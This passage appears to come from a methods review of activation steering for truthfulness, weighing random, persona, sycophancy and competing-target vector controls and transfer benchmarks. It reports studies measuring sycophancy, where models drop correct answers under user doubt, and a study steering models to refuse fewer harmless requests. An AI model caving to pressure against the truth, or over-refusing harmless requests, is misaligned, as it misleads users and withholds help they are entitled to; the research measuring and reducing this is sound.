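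*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives a reason to take this rival explanation seriously. It found that ready-made persona vectors, including one for a sceptic and one for a judge, could reduce sycophancy about as well as vectors built for that purpose. To test whether the personas simply made the model disagree with everything, the study steered a Qwen model on eight true and eight false claims, and an AI reviewer checked whether each response contained the correct fact. All 16 responses did under both the sceptic and the judge vectors.

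That is a sensible design for testing hedging and contradiction, but the sample is small. Even with no errors in 16 responses, the real error rate could be as high as 17%. The unsteered model also got everything right, so the test could have revealed harm but not improvement. A version for ITI would need harder claims, half of them true and half false.

The MASK benchmark measures honesty instead of accuracy, which removes the model's knowledge from the comparison. Herbster and colleagues found that their honesty vectors helped most when the model knew the relevant facts or the prompt supplied them, and less on questions about statistics. Even a large gain on MASK would not rule out the persona explanation, since a careful and honest character would also contradict itself less.

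### Truthfulness and resistance to pressure

A model may abandon a true answer as soon as the user objects. If ITI's vector made the model generally firmer or less willing to agree, it should also reduce this kind of sycophancy. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, using TruthfulQA questions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then changed to incorrect ones.

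They trained probes to recognise these reversals and steered the best heads away from the probe direction. The random vectors came from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the probe weights.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy rate (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction at the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
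| Sycophancy direction at the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

On Llama, the random direction's reduction was a third the size of the sycophancy direction's. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. That would leave 80 to 90 initially correct answers in each condition without the instruction and about 100 with it, so each rate has a standard error of about five points. The sycophancy direction's lead over the random one is therefore probably real on Llama, but could be chance on Gemma.

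Genadi and colleagues then compared this sycophancy direction with ITI's truthful direction on Gemma. Steering along the truthful direction made both the first and second answers more accurate but barely changed the sycophancy rate. Steering along the sycophancy direction lowered that rate with little effect on accuracy. We would expect this pattern if the two vectors controlled different things, and it is evidence against the idea that the truthful direction just makes the model more stubborn. But with so few answers, the test could have missed a moderate effect on sycophancy.

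The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine of −0.22, and their sets of top 32 heads had 32% of their members in common. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads with 256 outputs each, so unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.06, and unrelated sets would overlap by about 12%. The negative sign makes sense because the sycophancy direction points towards giving in, and the truthfulness direction points slightly away from that. The two directions therefore probably share a component, even though they had different effects.

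This experiment is stricter than a random control because both directions have a meaning and both affect the model. It still doesn't separate truth from hedging or from the wording of reference answers. That would require a comparison vector for each.

### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turn the use of rival directions into a formal test. They compare a vector $v_t$, built for a target $t$, with a vector $v_c$ that they build in the same way for a competitor $c$. If $Y_{it}(v)$ is the score of response $i$ on the target under vector $v$, then

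$$\mathrm{Spec}_i(t)=Y_{it}(v_t)-Y_{it}(v_c).$$

This defines specificity more narrowly than a comparison with random vectors does. Subtracting the competitor's score removes any effect that the target and competitor share, which subtracting the score under a random vector does not do. Xu and Sun also swap the target and competitor and average the results, so that a vector does not look specific merely because it is stronger.

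They use an equivalence test to establish that two vectors are practically interchangeable. They set the smallest useful difference in advance, at 1/12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and check whether the upper confidence bound on the specificity falls below it. A non-significant difference alone would not be enough, since it could come from too little data.

They applied the test to Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and utilitarianism, which judges them by welfare. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, an instruction to use one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, leaving a gap of 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors moved both scores together. All 18 combinations of model, strength and method of computing the vector fell below the useful margin. At the higher strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical text in between a twentieth and a third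 of the comparisons, depending on the model.

The vectors mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5 to 8% of their squared length distinguished the two frameworks. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and they passed the test in all three models when applied strongly enough, so the test can be passed.

Random vectors could mislead in this experiment even with scores for both frameworks. A random shift of the same length as the framework vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, and it looked about as selective as a shift along the axis that separates the frameworks.

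To adapt the test to ITI, an experimenter would compute a caution vector from cautious and direct answers to the same questions, with truth held constant, and apply it at the same heads. A judge would score every answer for both truth and caution. How much the two vectors can differ depends on their cosine $c$. For small shifts and vectors of equal length, Xu and Sun show that the specificity is a fraction

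$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

of what a shift of the same size along the separating axis would achieve. A cosine of 0.8 gives 0.32, so most of the effort of steering would go into what truth and caution have in common.

Truth and caution don't compete as clearly as two ethical theories do, because a cautious model may really say fewer false things. The experimenter should therefore report both scores under both vectors as well as their average. They could also use a short prompt asking for direct, correct answers to check that the scores can separate at all. Xu and Sun tested only ethics and tone, mostly with shifts at one layer that were much weaker than ITI's, so their result doesn't predict how ITI's vector would perform.

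### Transfer to other questions

A vector that depends on TruthfulQA's wording should lose its advantage on questions with different answers. Li and colleagues computed their vectors from TruthfulQA and tested them on real search queries from Natural Questions, trivia from TriviaQA, and exam questions in many subjects from MMLU. Yin and colleagues later ran a similar test on a chat model.

| Test | LLaMA-7B, accuracy without and with ITI (%) | Llama 2-7B-Chat, accuracy without and with ITI (%) |
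|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 to 51.3 | 62.9 to 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 to 91.1 | 76.5 to 72.7 |
| MMLU | 35.7 to 40.2 | 40.3 to 37.3 |

All three tests are multiple choice, so the model can't gain by declining to answer. The answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA are mostly short names or phrases, which leave little room for hedging. The gains on LLaMA-7B are therefore evidence that ITI's vector encodes more than refusal and the style of TruthfulQA's answers. They don't show that it encodes truth, because a more attentive or exam-like persona could also raise all three scores.

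On Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI raised MC1 on TruthfulQA from 33.7% to 40.0% but lowered accuracy on the three other benchmarks. A vector that made the model reject popular beliefs, or favour TruthfulQA's phrasing, would produce the same pattern. Yin and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. Their trained offsets raised MC1 to 54.5% while keeping the other three scores at or slightly above the unsteered level, so TruthfulQA scores can improve without these losses.

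The two columns aren't directly comparable. LLaMA-7B scores higher on TriviaQA than the newer chat model, which suggests that the prompts or scoring differed. Chat training may also have changed what the vector does, or the shift may have been too strong for the model.

Random directions would help explain both results. Testing an equally disruptive random shift on the chat model would show whether its scores fell because of disturbance in general or because of something in the truthful direction itself. On LLaMA-7B, a random shift would show how much of the 1.5 to 4.7 point gain came from truth labels. Gains of this size need a control because multiple-choice answers can change when two options are nearly tied. Ying and colleagues found that their own truth directions changed a model's confidence but didn't reliably flip its predictions. A caution vector should go through the same tests,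 since a random direction can't rule out caution as the cause.

Testing related behaviours within one dataset doesn't show whether the results transfer to others. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and to hallucinate less. Steering largely preserved general abilities and closely related behaviours on ordinary inputs, but it consistently failed to preserve the related behaviours when the inputs shifted. So a truth vector that leaves caution unchanged on TruthfulQA might still alter it on other questions.

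Average accuracy can also hide uneven effects. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that different questions needed different strengths before ITI produced a correct answer. When asked which flag is red with a gold star, Llama2-Chat-7B was wrong at every strength they tried. On Natural Questions, ITI raised their combined score by only 0.3 to 3.2 points across five models, even with directions computed from that dataset and the best of five strengths. Reporting how many answers steering corrected and how many it made wrong, for both truthful and random directions, would be more informative than the net change.

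Genadi and colleagues included a random direction in their transfer tests, and this changed the apparent size of the effect. On MMLU, steering Llama-3.2-3B away from sycophancy lowered the sycophancy rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, a drop of 5.1 points, but a random shift also lowered it by 2.0 points, to 61.9%. On Gemma, the sycophancy direction lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4%, while the random shift raised it to 53.8%, so comparing only with the unsteered model would have understated the direction's advantage.
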